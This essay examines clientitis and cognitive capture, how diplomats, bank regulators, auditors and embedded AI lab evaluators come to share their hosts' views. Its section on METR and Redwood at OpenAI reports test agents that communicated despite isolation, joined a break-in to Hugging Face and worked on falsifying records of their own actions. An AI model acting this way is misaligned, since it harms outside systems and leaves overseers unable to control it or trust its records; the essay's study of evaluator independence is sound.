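# Clientitis and Cognitive Capture: How Reviewers Come to Share the Views of Those They Review

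## What clientitis is and who is prone to it

Clientitis is a term from American diplomacy for a fault of officers who serve abroad. An officer with clientitis begins to explain and defend the host government as if it were his client, when his job is to report on it to his own government. Diplomats also call this clientism or localitis, or say more loosely that a colleague has "gone native". The US State Department warns new ambassadors about it in their training, and it moves officers to another post every two or three years partly to prevent it.

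Turner Shelton, the US ambassador to Nicaragua in the early 1970s, had a severe case of clientitis. *In Ambassador We Don't Trust* (2013), drawn from the oral histories collected by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, includes the memories of James Cheek, Shelton's political counselor. Shelton admired the dictator Anastasio Somoza so openly that Washington at times had to warn him about it, and Cheek spent much of his posting working against his own chief. Somoza put Shelton's portrait on the twenty-córdoba note. The banknote is real, but Cheek's account is hardly neutral, since he thought Shelton "the worst of the worst".

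Diplomats coined the term clientitis, but people in many other jobs are exposed to it. A bank examiner may spend years in one bank's offices. An audit partner may sign the same company's accounts for a decade, and a defence attaché may come to see a war as the local general staff does. In each case, a reviewer studies or oversees a host (a government, firm or laboratory) for someone who cannot easily check the result.

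### Clientitis, cognitive capture and material capture

A reviewer has clientitis when he defends the host he should be reporting on. The term doesn't specify why he does this, and there are two quite different explanations.

Material capture means favouring the host in return for money, a job or some other benefit. In 2008 the inspector general of the US Interior Department reported that about a third of the staff in an office that handled oil royalties had accepted gifts from the oil companies they dealt with. Investigators could establish this because gifts leave receipts and witnesses.

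Cognitive capture occurs when a reviewer adopts the assumptions and outlook of the people he reviews, without bribery or any conscious bargain. He believes what he writes, so testing his sincerity would not reveal the problem, and he would be offended by the suggestion that he had been bribed.

Scholars of regulation took some time to distinguish gradual drift toward an industry's side from an exchange of favours. In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that American regulatory commissions go through a life cycle. A commission starts out as a crusader, soon after the scandal that led Congress to create it. Public attention then moves elsewhere, leaving the regulated industry as the only party still interested, and the commission ends up protecting that industry from change. In 1971 the economist George Stigler described regulation as an exchange rather than a drift. An industry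 wants things that only the state can give, such as barriers against new competitors, and offers votes and campaign money in return. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. He found higher limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, and in states where railway hauls were longer and trucks therefore competed less with the railways.

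In August 2008 Willem Buiter, an economist who had sat on the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, argued that the Federal Reserve had taken on Wall Street's aims and fears, although nobody had bought, blackmailed or bribed it. He said its officials had absorbed the financial industry's view of reality "as if by osmosis", and called this cognitive regulatory capture. He preferred to explain it by social psychology and the behaviour of small groups, whereas Stigler's followers looked to concentrated financial stakes.

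Buiter's main example was the Fed's decision of 21 January 2008. Share prices had fallen steeply in Europe while the American markets were closed for a holiday. The Fed held an unscheduled meeting and cut its policy rate by three quarters of a percentage point. Buiter could find no news to justify the haste except the fall in prices and the fear it caused among financiers. Some of the selling may have come from the French bank Société Générale, which was unwinding a rogue trader's positions, apparently without the Fed's knowledge.

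### Who is prone to it

*The State Department's Structure Puts It at Odds with the White House* (Ferrara, 1988), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, traced clientitis to the ordinary conditions of a diplomat's career. Foreign Service officers spend years learning the language and manners of one region, but their work does not refresh their knowledge of their own country. Their superiors judge them by how warm relations are with the host country, so an officer who takes a tough line without orders risks a poor rating. Officers based in Washington can develop clientitis too. Ferrara's example is the desk officer for Yemen, who will fight to revise a long cable that mentions Yemen only in passing.

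Henry Kissinger held a similar view, so he made regular rotation the rule. Michael Rubin, in the Washington Examiner's *Kissinger's legacy in the Foreign Service* (2023), adds that the problem grew worse after 1949, when a reform reorganised the department into geographic bureaus. The staff of a regional bureau have a professional reason to think their region important.

In these accounts, long immersion is the most likely cause. In *Nothing but the Truth*, the historian Jerry Sweeney (2006) looked for clientism in an older set of dispatches and found a less orderly pattern. In his view, an envoy is at fault once he crosses "the line from counselor to advocate". Sweeney studied seven American envoys who served in South America around the time of the War of the Triple Alliance, in which Paraguay fought Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay from the mid-1860s until 1870. He expected clientism to be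 most likely in the two who served longest, James Watson Webb and Charles Washburn.

| Envoy | Host | Time in post | Attitude in his dispatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | Brazil | 7½ years | Held Brazil blameless for the war; called Paraguay's ruler a tyrant |
| Washburn | Paraguay | about 7 years | Fond of the Paraguayans; loathed their ruler, Francisco Solano López; suspicious of Brazil |
| Kirk | Argentina, later also Uruguay | about 6 years, in two spells | Had no wish to interfere |
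| Blow | Brazil | under 2 years | Made no personal comment on the war |
| Asboth | Argentina and Uruguay | 15 months | Feared Brazilian expansion |
| Worthington | Argentina | 10 months | Dispassionate, even about mass executions in Paraguay |
| McMahon | Paraguay | 6 months | Championed Paraguay; proposed American intervention |

Webb fits the theory. He took Brazil's side so firmly that the State Department reprimanded him for the tone of his reports, and he tried to talk a colleague out of taking up the post in Paraguay. Yet he loathed his own post, so an envoy can evidently take a host's side without enjoying the job. Washburn stayed almost as long and came to detest the government he was accredited to, but remained attached to its people. Martin McMahon was the most complete advocate, though he had been in Paraguay for only half a year. He went on lobbying for the country after his recall,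 when it had little left to offer him, which suggests conviction more than self-interest. Seven men are too few to settle anything, and their classification rests on one historian's reading of their letters, but the cases do show that time in post cannot be the whole cause.

Intelligence officers can face the same charge. ProPublica reports that President Biden's envoy to El Salvador had the CIA station chief there removed amid allegations that he was "too close" to President Nayib Bukele. The station chief was an ally of the previous ambassador, a Trump appointee who had helped raise Bukele's standing among Republicans and may have seen that closeness as part of doing the job well.

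A newer group of reviewers evaluates AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. The labs test their own models, and so do outsiders such as the British government's AI Security Institute and non-profit organisations like METR. Until recently these outsiders mostly worked at a distance, with access to a model for a limited time. In 2026 some of them became embedded evaluators, who work inside the company on terms it has agreed to, with access to its staff, systems and internal records. Their position is much the same as a resident bank examiner's.

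### Captured or persuaded?

People send reviewers to live close to a host so that they can learn things they could not learn from a distance. What reviewers learn will change their minds. Sometimes they come to agree with the host because the host was right, but to the home office this looks exactly like capture.

In 1990, as American forces gathered in the Gulf, Secretary of State James Baker asked Saudi Arabia to help pay for them. The Washington Examiner's *Clientitis* (2009) reprints Baker's recollection that his ambassador, Chas Freeman, urged him to go easy because the Saudis were "strapped for money". Baker disagreed. The headline implies that Freeman's advice was a case of clientitis. But an ambassador in Riyadh was well placed to know whether the Saudi treasury was short of cash, and Freeman could have been fond of the Saudis and still correct about their finances.

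Ferrara's main example has the same weakness. Congress had voted to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's observer office at the United Nations, and the State Department fought the closure, in part because most foreign governments opposed it. Ferrara took this as proof that diplomats think of foreign reactions first. But a few months earlier, a federal judge had ruled that the law did not override the treaty under which the UN has its headquarters in New York, and the office stayed open. The diplomats did pay attention to foreign opinion, but the law also supported their position.

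A single report can seldom show which of the two has happened, but a record of many reports can, at least in principle.

The most direct check for capture is whether a reviewer's mistakes lean towards the host. A reviewer who is simply learning should sometimes be too kind to the host and sometimes too harsh, and his errors should shrink as he learns. A captured reviewer's errors lean towards the host, and lean further with time. The check requires many judgements that can be compared with known outcomes, such as a bank failure or a coup. If ten of an unbiased reviewer's judgements prove wrong, there is still about a one in eighteen chance that eight or more of those errors favour the host, and few reviewers leave behind even ten clear errors. The lean should also be measured against what happened, not against opinion at headquarters, which may have started out too suspicious of the host.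 In that case, a reviewer who moves towards the host's view becomes more accurate.

Another check is to give the same evidence to a newcomer. If somebody with no history at the host reads the file and reaches the same view, that view probably comes from the evidence. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because an experienced reviewer knows things that never reach the file, such as which official tends to exaggerate, and the newcomer may be the one who is wrong. In Paraguay, McMahon replaced Washburn and within months reported the opposite about López. One of them had misjudged López, but their disagreement alone doesn't show which. Agreement can also mislead when both readers come from the same profession and share its assumptions. A regulator may share an industry's outlook because of his own free-market convictions or his agency's routines, rather than because the industry influenced him.

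Captured reviewers should also change their views mainly where the host has something to gain, while reviewers who have learned how the host works will revise their opinions on many subjects, including some that embarrass it. Webb proposed a mediated peace in 1866 for fear that a longer war would ruin Brazil's finances, sympathised with Brazil when it refused, and always held it blameless. The Brazilian government had a stake in all three matters. Washburn easily passes this test. But a reviewer's job is mostly to deal with matters where the host has a stake, so honest learning will also be concentrated there, which makes it hard to distinguish from capture.

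Buiter's case against the Fed shows why such checks need care. He claimed that the Fed cut rates more when share prices fell than the effect of those prices on the economy could justify. He conceded that this is hard to establish. Falling share prices reduce spending and can foreshadow a recession, so a central bank with no sympathy for bankers would also cut rates. His argument about interest rates is weaker now that economists have dated the start of the American recession to December 2007, a month before the emergency cut. His complaints about the terms of the Fed's lending hold up better. For instance, the Fed let securities dealers borrow against collateral that the dealers' own clearing agents had valued. That arrangement plainly suited the borrowers, and it is hard to see what economic news could have justified it.

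### The cost of the accusation

Anthony Lake joined the Foreign Service in 1962, served in Vietnam and later became President Clinton's national security adviser. In *Somoza Falling*, his 1989 book on American policy towards Nicaragua, he accepted that clientitis is a real danger but warned that officials who make the accusation by reflex can deter officers from sending accurate analysis. An officer who knows that Washington will read any favourable sentence about the host as a symptom of clientitis has good reason to leave it out. The reports then become biased against the host, and headquarters cannot detect the bias because it has no independent view of the country.

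Something similar happened over Vietnam, although there the unwelcome news was bad news. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2017), Washington did not tolerate candour from its diplomats or military officers, who were under pressure to produce figures that showed progress. Their reports confirmed the administration's preconceptions, and its mistakes grew. They had adapted to the wishes of their own capital, a failing for which diplomats have no word as popular as "clientitis". The journal quotes the maxim "Governments that condone candor will get it. Those that don't, won't" from Chas Freeman, the ambassador whose advice on Saudi finances the *Washington Examiner* cited as an example of clientitis.

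Lake's objection concerns who should make the charge of clientitis and on what grounds. Ferrara wanted more presidential appointees in the department and career officers whose promotions depended on the success of the president's policies. Such officers would be less likely to plead for foreign governments, but also less likely to report that the president's policy was failing. Lake drew the opposite lesson from his time in Nixon's White House, where he worked for Kissinger and disagreed with him. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) quotes him as saying that smart bosses ask for alternative perspectives and "hear all the facts", because they have the biggest personal stake in getting their decisions right.

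## How dependence on the host shapes what a reviewer sees and says

A reviewer can find out very little without the host's help, because the host keeps the records and employs the people who know what they mean. Some reviewers can legally force the host to open its files, as a bank examiner can when he asks for the loan book. An ambassador has no such power over a foreign ministry, and an outside evaluator at an AI lab sees what the lab has agreed to show. Even the examiner relies on the bank's staff to tell him which of its many thousands of loans are worth examining.

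A reviewer learns more if the host trusts him, because people are franker with someone they expect to treat them gently. When he writes his report, he knows that the host can refuse him the next visit or grant it on worse terms. Both can influence him without friendship or threats.

### Why a tough monitor may hear less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models how a company board's toughness as a monitor affects what the chief executive tells it. Directors advise the chief executive and also monitor him for the shareholders, and they use the same information for both. A chief executive who tells the board what he knows gets better advice, but a well-informed board also monitors him more closely and may take over a decision he wanted to make himself.

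The argument rests on four assumptions. The chief executive knows things about the company that the directors cannot easily discover. He values their advice, because he too gains when the company does well. He also wants to run things his own way, and his favourite projects do not always suit the shareholders. Independent directors monitor him harder than directors who are close to him. On these assumptions, he will confide in a friendly board but may keep quiet in front of an independent one, which can then neither advise nor monitor him well. Shareholders can therefore do better with a somewhat friendly board than with an independent one.

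A simplified version with invented numbers shows how much friendliness this justifies. Suppose that advice on a problem is worth 3 to the chief executive and that he loses 10 if the board steps in. If the board has no other way of finding out, he will report problems only if it steps in at most three times in ten. Shareholders do best with a board that steps in exactly that often, because he would tell a tougher board nothing, and a softer one would act less often on what he told it. Now suppose the directors have their own sources and would discover half the problems anyway. Staying silent is then riskier, so he will report to a board that steps in up to six times in ten. If they would discover more than seven in ten, he does best to report every problem, even if they always step in. So the better a monitor's own sources are, the less friendly it needs to be.

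In Adams and Ferreira's model, the owners choose how friendly a board to have, whereas clientitis develops without anyone choosing it. A reviewer who grows friendlier with each year in the post will at some point reach a level beyond which more friendliness gets him no more information. He will have no way of noticing, because his hosts will keep confiding in him.

The model also depends on the chief executive wanting the advice. A host that only wants a clean report has no reason to tell even the friendliest reviewer awkward facts. AI labs are probably somewhere in between, since they want to hear about dangerous faults in their models but also want a good write-up.

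### What a sympathetic envoy can do

The political scientist David Lindsey suggested that an ambassador's sympathy with the host can also be useful to the leader who sends them. Leaders can now telephone each other, yet they still send ambassadors, and they often choose people who are fond of the other side. Edvard Beneš, the president of Czechoslovakia, kept Zdeněk Fierlinger as his ambassador in Moscow although his inner circle told him that Fierlinger was pro-Soviet. In *Essays on Information and Conflict*, Lindsey (2016) suggested that Beneš may have kept Fierlinger because of those views. The argument is in the chapter *Diplomacy Through Agents*, which Lindsey published as an article the following year.

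Lindsey's model starts with a foreign government that adopts a policy harmful to a leader. The leader can force it to back down, by sanctions or war for example, but that would cost him an amount *c*, so he will do it only if the harm is greater than *c*. His envoy knows how great the harm is. She minds it less than he does by an amount *β*, which is her bias towards the host, so she objects only when the harm is greater than *β*. The host knows her bias. When she objects, it can work out the chance that her leader will really act:

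chance of action = P(harm > *c*) ÷ P(harm > *β*)

An envoy with no bias objects to every harmful policy, including many that her leader would put up with, so the host discounts what she says. As her bias rises towards *c*, she drops the minor complaints and the ratio rises towards one. Lindsey proved that the leader always does best with an envoy whose bias is strictly between zero and *c*. A little bias is better than none because the leader gains more from being believed on serious matters than he loses by letting trivial ones go. A bias as large as *c* is too much because the envoy would never bluff for him, and he would lose the benefit of the bluffs that work.

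In Lindsey's worked example, *c* is 1 and the leader would use force in half of all cases. If the envoy has no bias, her objection means action about 59 times in 100. The host gives way voluntarily in only about 1 per cent of cases, and conflict follows in nearly half. The best envoy has a bias of about 0.51. Her objection means action about 73 times in 100, enough to make the host give way in roughly 69 per cent of cases, and conflict almost disappears.

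This argument supports sympathetic messengers, but a bank examiner or an AI evaluator has a different job. He carries no threats to the host and reports on the host to someone else. Lindsey considered that job too and reached the opposite answer. If the government that receives the information chooses the agent, it should choose someone as biased as possible towards itself. Such an agent raises the alarm exactly when the danger is real, so the government loses nothing by his loyalty. Lindsey concluded that leaders have good reason to keep diplomacy separate from intelligence and advice.

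That result assumes that the agent already knows the facts. Most reviewers have to get them from the host, so trust matters again. Lindsey's 2023 book, *Delegated Diplomacy*, models how a sympathetic envoy can get information that the host would not give to a loyal one. Spokojny (2023), a former American diplomat, summarises the book's case studies of two ambassadors during the First World War in *Review Essay 516*. Walter Hines Page, the American ambassador in London, was known to admire Britain. British officials trusted him far more than they trusted his president and told him sensitive information. James Gerard, in Berlin, repeated Washington's positions and became irrelevant as the two governments misread each other.

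But London and Berlin also differed in how much they had to gain from talking frankly to an American, so the contrast between Page and Gerard may be due as much to the hosts as to the two men. Lindsey's statistics show that leaders tend to send envoys who sympathise with the host but, as Spokojny notes, not that such envoys do better. Spokojny also thinks Lindsey is too quick to leave reporting to the intelligence services, since thousands of diplomats still write reports, and he suggests that this work may require diplomats who fully share their government's aims. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) found none of the case studies particularly convincing and complained that Lindsey did not distinguish career ambassadors from political appointees.

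The book also gives an example of how this sort of trust can do harm. President Kennedy was close to David Ormsby-Gore, the British ambassador in Washington, and said he trusted him like a member of his own cabinet. During the Cuban missile crisis, Ormsby-Gore regularly withheld vital information from London to support the Americans, so his own government did not get the full benefit of his superb access. A reviewer who wins the host's confidence also has to report back fully, and that confidence can make this harder.

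### American reporting on Iran before 1979

In the 1970s the United States relied heavily on the Shah of Iran. He bought American weapons and allowed the CIA to run listening posts that followed Soviet missile tests. An embassy that cultivated his enemies would have put this at risk. According to *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran*, an article in a Yale journal of international affairs, American intelligence sources in Iran dealt mainly with the Shah's court and had little contact with ordinary Iranians, let alone the opposition. The incoming ambassador, William Sullivan, admitted that he knew little about the country. Mass protests grew during 1978, but the CIA's analysts did not conclude until early November that the Shah might fall. He left Iran in January 1979.

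A few months later, John Devlin and Robert Jervis, a political scientist who advised the CIA, reviewed the record for the agency. Their secret post-mortem, *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis mid-1977* (1979), is now public, and Jervis reprinted it with the CIA's comments in *Why Intelligence Fails*. Devlin and Jervis confirmed that the information from the field was thin. It covered the views of the elite, but the analysts needed to know what the wider society thought and how strongly people felt about it. The embassy in Tehran, which was closest to the Shah, was also more optimistic about him than the analysts at home, as one would expect from dependence on the host.

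Another drawback of talking to the court was that the court was baffled by the protesters too, so better relations with the palace could not have explained them. According to a May 1978 cable from Tehran, the Shah said that either his government was doing something wrong or the protesters were all crazy, and asked, "Can so many all be crazy?"

Still, Devlin and Jervis put more weight on what the analysts already believed. Most of them assumed that the Shah was strong and would use force if matters became serious, and that his opponents were weak and divided and would split. Almost nothing short of a collapse could have disproved either belief. The Shah could always crack down later, and analysts took his restraint as a sign that the trouble was not serious. As late as 6 September 1978, a draft estimate stated that the government could use as much force as it needed. Yet the Shah had vacillated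 all year, and he had said that his programme of liberalisation ruled out wide repression. The United States was itself urging him to use as little force as possible. The central argument of *The View from Somewhere*, a later paper on the same failure, is that the estimates left out the effect of American policy on the Shah's response to the unrest.

The analysts' working habits protected these beliefs. They wrote mainly for a daily bulletin of short items, each tied to the latest report. Throughout the period, nobody wrote a paper mainly about whether the regime could be overthrown. Each analyst worked on "his" country behind what Devlin and Jervis called a psychological fence, and colleagues seldom challenged one another's basic judgements. An assessment of the Shah's immediate prospects was finally requested on 12 September. It took a week to agree to produce it, and the State Department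 took ten more days to draft it. By then the streets were temporarily quiet, and the department concluded in its draft that the Shah was no longer in immediate danger.

The Shah's control over access does not fully explain the failure, because some of the missing information was available in the United States. Academics and other experts outside the government knew about the opposition and about Iranians beyond the elite, and some of them disagreed with the official view. The CIA's analysts were not in touch with these experts, though they could have contacted them without the Shah's permission.

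Some warnings did reach Washington. A U.S. House report on the affair found that by 11 May the daily bulletin was reporting little room for compromise between the Shah and his opponents, although in September it was again stressing the strength of the Shah and his army. *Policy Perception and Misperception* goes further and argues that the reports of September 1978 were dire enough to shake an open-minded policymaker's faith in the Shah. Wider contacts would have produced more such warnings, but the people receiving them were already explaining them away.

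Devlin and Jervis set out to judge how the analysts used the information they had. They did not examine its quality or how it could have been improved, so they were likely to find more fault with the analysts' reasoning than with their access to information. Their evidence supports the limited conclusion that dependence on the Shah left a gap in what Americans knew about Iran, and that the analysts' prior beliefs and routines kept them from noticing how much the gap mattered.

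### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

Outside evaluators of AI models began with even less access than the diplomats in Tehran. METR described its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots and asked people not to call it an audit. It worked under non-disclosure agreements and had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. The evaluators who tested OpenAI's GPT-4 could not give the model extra training to bring out hidden abilities, and they never had access to the version that OpenAI released.

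By 2026 the access was much better. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outsiders work in its offices: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of this arrangement in unusual detail.

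OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover. The terms excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans for putting things right. The investigators took no fee but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits for their experiments. They could publish the general scope and terms of the arrangement, and OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than a hundred verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

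OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They explained in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with the companies and wants them to keep sharing bad news voluntarily. They were aware that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after serious incidents, and wrote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

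The reviewers said "we stand by our substantive claims and conclusions" on the questions in scope. In their defence, they said OpenAI had brought them in while its own investigation was still going on, and had answered questions and supplied more data when they asked. At the top of the report, they stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the text said so.

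The contents support them to a fair extent. Wijk and colleagues reported that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They also reported that agents had worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. A company free to choose which findings to publish would be unlikely to choose these. The influence acknowledged in the footnote is more likely to show in emphasis and tone, where readers cannot trace it because nobody outside has seen the earlier drafts. The assurance about redactions also does not cover the subjects that the terms excluded from the start.

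Access did improve during the work. The investigators had planned one two-day visit but made three visits totaling six days. OpenAI invited them back for the last visit after their second report pointed out that their data was incomplete, and it gave them a fuller set of transcripts. This could be read as an example of Adams and Ferreira's result that a cooperative reviewer learns more. It also shows that reviewers have some leverage. OpenAI wanted a credible independent report, and a complaint in it about incomplete data would have been awkward for the company.

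### The price of the next visit

Rough arithmetic shows why an honest evaluator might soften a report. Suppose that publishing one harsh finding makes the lab ten percentage points more likely never to invite him back, and that he expects ten more visits, each of which would turn up something equally important. By publishing, he would lose one future finding on average, which is as much as he would gain. If the finding is any less important than the future ones, he should leave it out, even if he cares only about informing the public. The same reasoning will apply next year, and as long as he expects many more visits, he can keep leaving things out for good reasons throughout his career.

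The investigators worried more broadly about whether any developer would invite outsiders in after an incident. Even an evaluator who never wanted to work with OpenAI again would have had that reason to be careful. The pressure would be weaker if evaluators had a legal right to return, because a harsh report could not end their access.

The labs and the evaluators were still negotiating the terms of embedded work in October 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. But Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October because they feared for their trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed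 to have progressed.

Both companies disputed part of this account. OpenAI said that it wanted no right of approval over whole reports, that it normally removes confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it has made major redactions. A person with experience of earlier dealings told Reuters that the facts a lab considers secret can be the ones an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. An evaluator who thinks a redaction goes too far can object or say so in print, but he also knows that the lab decides whether he is invited back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators understand, "explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up in return for their privileged access.

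Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods and conclusions and decide what to publish. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the firms learn how its models operate and the two sides establish a working relationship. This is sensible because newcomers make more technical mistakes. But a new evaluator then receives its freedom to publish from the company it evaluates, after a period in which that company approved everything it wrote. A firm that wants this freedom has a reason to be agreeable until it gets it, and may stay agreeable afterward out of habit.

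One proposal in the talks would bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would make it harder for secrets to reach a rival, but it would also take away the evaluator's other customers. A firm with teams in three labs can risk offending one of them, while a firm limited to one has no other customer if that lab loses patience with it.

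## How reviewers come to identify with the people they review

An evaluator whose access to the lab was secure would still work beside its staff every day. He might come to like them, admire what they have built or think of himself as one of them, and then he would favour the lab even with nothing to gain. Buiter's comparison with osmosis doesn't explain how a reviewer adopts the host's outlook.

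### Identity, status and relationships

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) tried to explain why American bank regulators had so often taken the banks' side in the two decades before the crisis of 2007–2009. One of his examples is a lawsuit by Barbara Smiley, a Californian who said Citibank's late fees broke her state's law. During the case, the federal agency that supervised Citibank proposed a rule that counted late fees as interest. As a result, the bank had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where it had based its credit card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the agency, and Citibank won.

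The agency may have been doing the bank a favour, but it also had a respectable argument, because a bank that doesn't have to follow fifty states' rules on fees may be able to lend more cheaply. Kwak thought many regulators sincerely believed such arguments, and asked why the banks persuaded them more than the other side did. He answered that when a question is technical and the experts disagree, people judge an argument partly by who makes it. He called the result cultural capture and described three ways it happens.

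People trust members of their own group more, even when the group means very little. When experimenters sort strangers into groups on some trivial basis, the strangers give more money to members of their own group and punish them less. The Swiss army assigned officer trainees to platoons at random, and the trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than they trusted trainees from other platoons.

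A regulator's judgment depends a good deal on which group he thinks he belongs to. One who sees himself as a guardian of efficient markets will be more open to the banks' case on late fees than one who sees himself as a defender of borrowers, though both may want ordinary people to be better off. Kwak contrasted bank regulators with the staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who often join because they want to protect the environment. Scholars often cite that agency as one that the industries it regulates have not captured, although some critics say environmental groups have captured it instead.

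Status works differently, because people defer to those who rank above them even on subjects where the rank is irrelevant. In one experiment, the organisers named some participants "stars", supposedly for their answers to a trivia quiz but in effect at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Before the crisis, bankers had wealth, glamour and the support of eminent economists, including several Nobel laureates. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics of a bank's risk model had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew to be crude and a new theory that famous people endorsed. Choosing the theory was defensible, because the approval of experts is some evidence that a theory is right, so deference to status is hard to tell from ordinary respect for expertise.

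Relationships matter because people care what their regular acquaintances think of them. A study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's productivity depended on the productivity of the colleagues directly behind her, who could watch her work, but only if they often shared shifts. Steve Randy Waldman, a financial blogger, attended a meeting with Treasury officials in 2009 and left more sympathetic to them. He wrote that he had "been corrupted, a little", though the only material benefit on offer was cookies. Industry has far more opportunities than the public to build relationships with regulators. In early 2011 the chairman of the agency that regulates derivatives estimated that large institutions and corporations accounted for more than 90 per cent of 475 meetings held over five months.

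Each of the three can operate without the others. A regulator who dislikes banks may still meet a bank's lawyer every morning at the school gate and want to stay on good terms with her. The three may also last for different lengths of time. A friendship with a particular banker probably matters less once the regulator is assigned to another bank, but he keeps his idea of who he is.

The experiments show cause because they assigned people to groups, or gave out the star, at random. But they mostly involved small sums in artificial games, and Kwak had to infer that the same tendencies can shift the policy of a federal agency. He acknowledged that it would usually be impossible to prove this of any actual decision, because a regulator always has several reasons for what he believes. Some readers liked the idea but asked how he could show that it happened. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in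 Black and White*, fully conceded the point, adding that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them.

Kwak still thought it unwise to guard only against bribery, since an industry that cannot buy its regulators will look for other ways to influence them. That is a good reason to take cultural capture seriously, but it does not show how large the effect is. He also suggested that cultural capture may be harder to undo than material capture. A regulator who sides with an industry for money would change sides for more money, while one who identifies with it does not know why he agrees and so cannot easily correct himself.

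### How small accommodations build up

Kwak explains why a reviewer might lean towards the host in the first place. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), a group of psychologists and management scholars, explained how a slight lean could turn into complicity. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, written after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, they called this process moral seduction. They argued that most auditors who give way to a client never decide to be corrupt and do not notice the pressures accumulating.

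They illustrated this with an invented auditor. In the first year, he accepts an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. In the second, the client goes slightly past the edge. Objecting would raise the question of why he accepted almost the same thing a year before, so he lets it pass. In the third year, he approves a clear violation and hopes the client will correct it before the next audit. By the fourth, he and the client are both hiding what they have done.

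Two findings about decisions make it plausible that an auditor would keep quiet. People tend to persist with a course of action to justify having begun it, and they tend to gamble when every option involves a loss. If the auditor speaks up, he will certainly lose income and standing now and disappoint people he works with every day. If he keeps quiet, he risks a worse disgrace later.

Reviewers usually judge work that someone else has drafted, which adds to the danger. People accept a biased proposal from someone else more readily than they make one themselves, and an auditor approves or rejects accounts that the client has written. A bank examiner who reads the bank's own assessment of its risks is in much the same position, and so is an AI evaluator who comments on a lab's draft safety report. Reviewers with a stake in the answer also scrutinize unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome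 evidence.

Making a reviewer justify his decisions helps only if he cannot guess what his audience wants to hear. He looks for reasons to agree with a client or boss whose views are well known, but tends to criticise his own reasoning first when he answers to people whose expertise he respects and whose opinions he cannot predict. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had an internal group meant to hold its auditors to the highest standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

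The four-year slide is a hypothesis, not the history of an actual audit, but experiments do support the claim that such a bias can be sincere. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) compared people's public statements with their private judgements after they became affiliated with one side of a dispute. The affiliation biased their private judgements too, even when they had clear incentives to be objective, so they apparently believed what they were saying.

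This sincerity makes the theory hard to test on real auditors. At US Securities and Exchange Commission hearings in 2000, heads of the large accounting firms said that nobody had shown that consulting work had tainted a single audit. Moore and colleagues replied that an auditor with an unconscious bias has no corrupt plan to write down, and that tracing one smoker's lung cancer to cigarettes is nearly as hard. The comparison is fair, but doctors could compare the cancer rates of smokers and non-smokers, and the case against auditors needs similar evidence. The accounting scholar Mark Nelson thought that reformers should collect more data before changing the system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, answered that doing nothing was the greater risk and that the industry had used arguments like his to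 protect itself.

Kwak's account and moral seduction differ on when reviewers become biased toward the host. If the bias comes from defending their own past decisions, as in moral seduction, it should grow with tenure, and a newcomer with no decisions to defend should start without it. If it comes from sharing a background with the host's staff, as Kwak argues, a newcomer may already be biased on arrival.

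### What surveys and experiments have found

Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, tried to measure identification directly. They sent an anonymous questionnaire to all the financial supervisors at the Dutch central bank and at the authority that polices conduct in Dutch financial markets. About half of Dutch supervisors had come from the industry. Respondents rated their agreement, on a seven-point scale, with statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". Another item asked whether they said "we" or "they" when talking about the sector.

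Supervisors who had worked longer in the industry identified with it more, but the correlation was weak (0.17), and years in the industry accounted for about 3 per cent of the differences in identification. Supervisors who identified more with the industry also rated their own performance lower, a link of similar size that held only among those who felt little solidarity with other supervisors.

The study's weak point is its performance measure. To keep the survey anonymous, Veltrop and de Haan could not ask anyone's manager, so they asked each supervisor how his boss would rate him on items such as completing his assigned duties. These ratings correlated at only 0.17 with the supervisors' formal yearly evaluations, which some refused to disclose. A supervisor can also complete all his duties and still be lenient, particularly if his boss shares his sympathies. The study links identification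 to poorer self-reported performance, but it does not show that supervisors were lenient with banks.

Veltrop and de Haan also used a statistical method that treats years in the industry as an outside influence on identification, and concluded that identification caused the poorer performance. The method works only if those years affect performance in no other way. That is doubtful, because working in a bank teaches people things that are useful to a supervisor. It is safer to read the result as a correlation.

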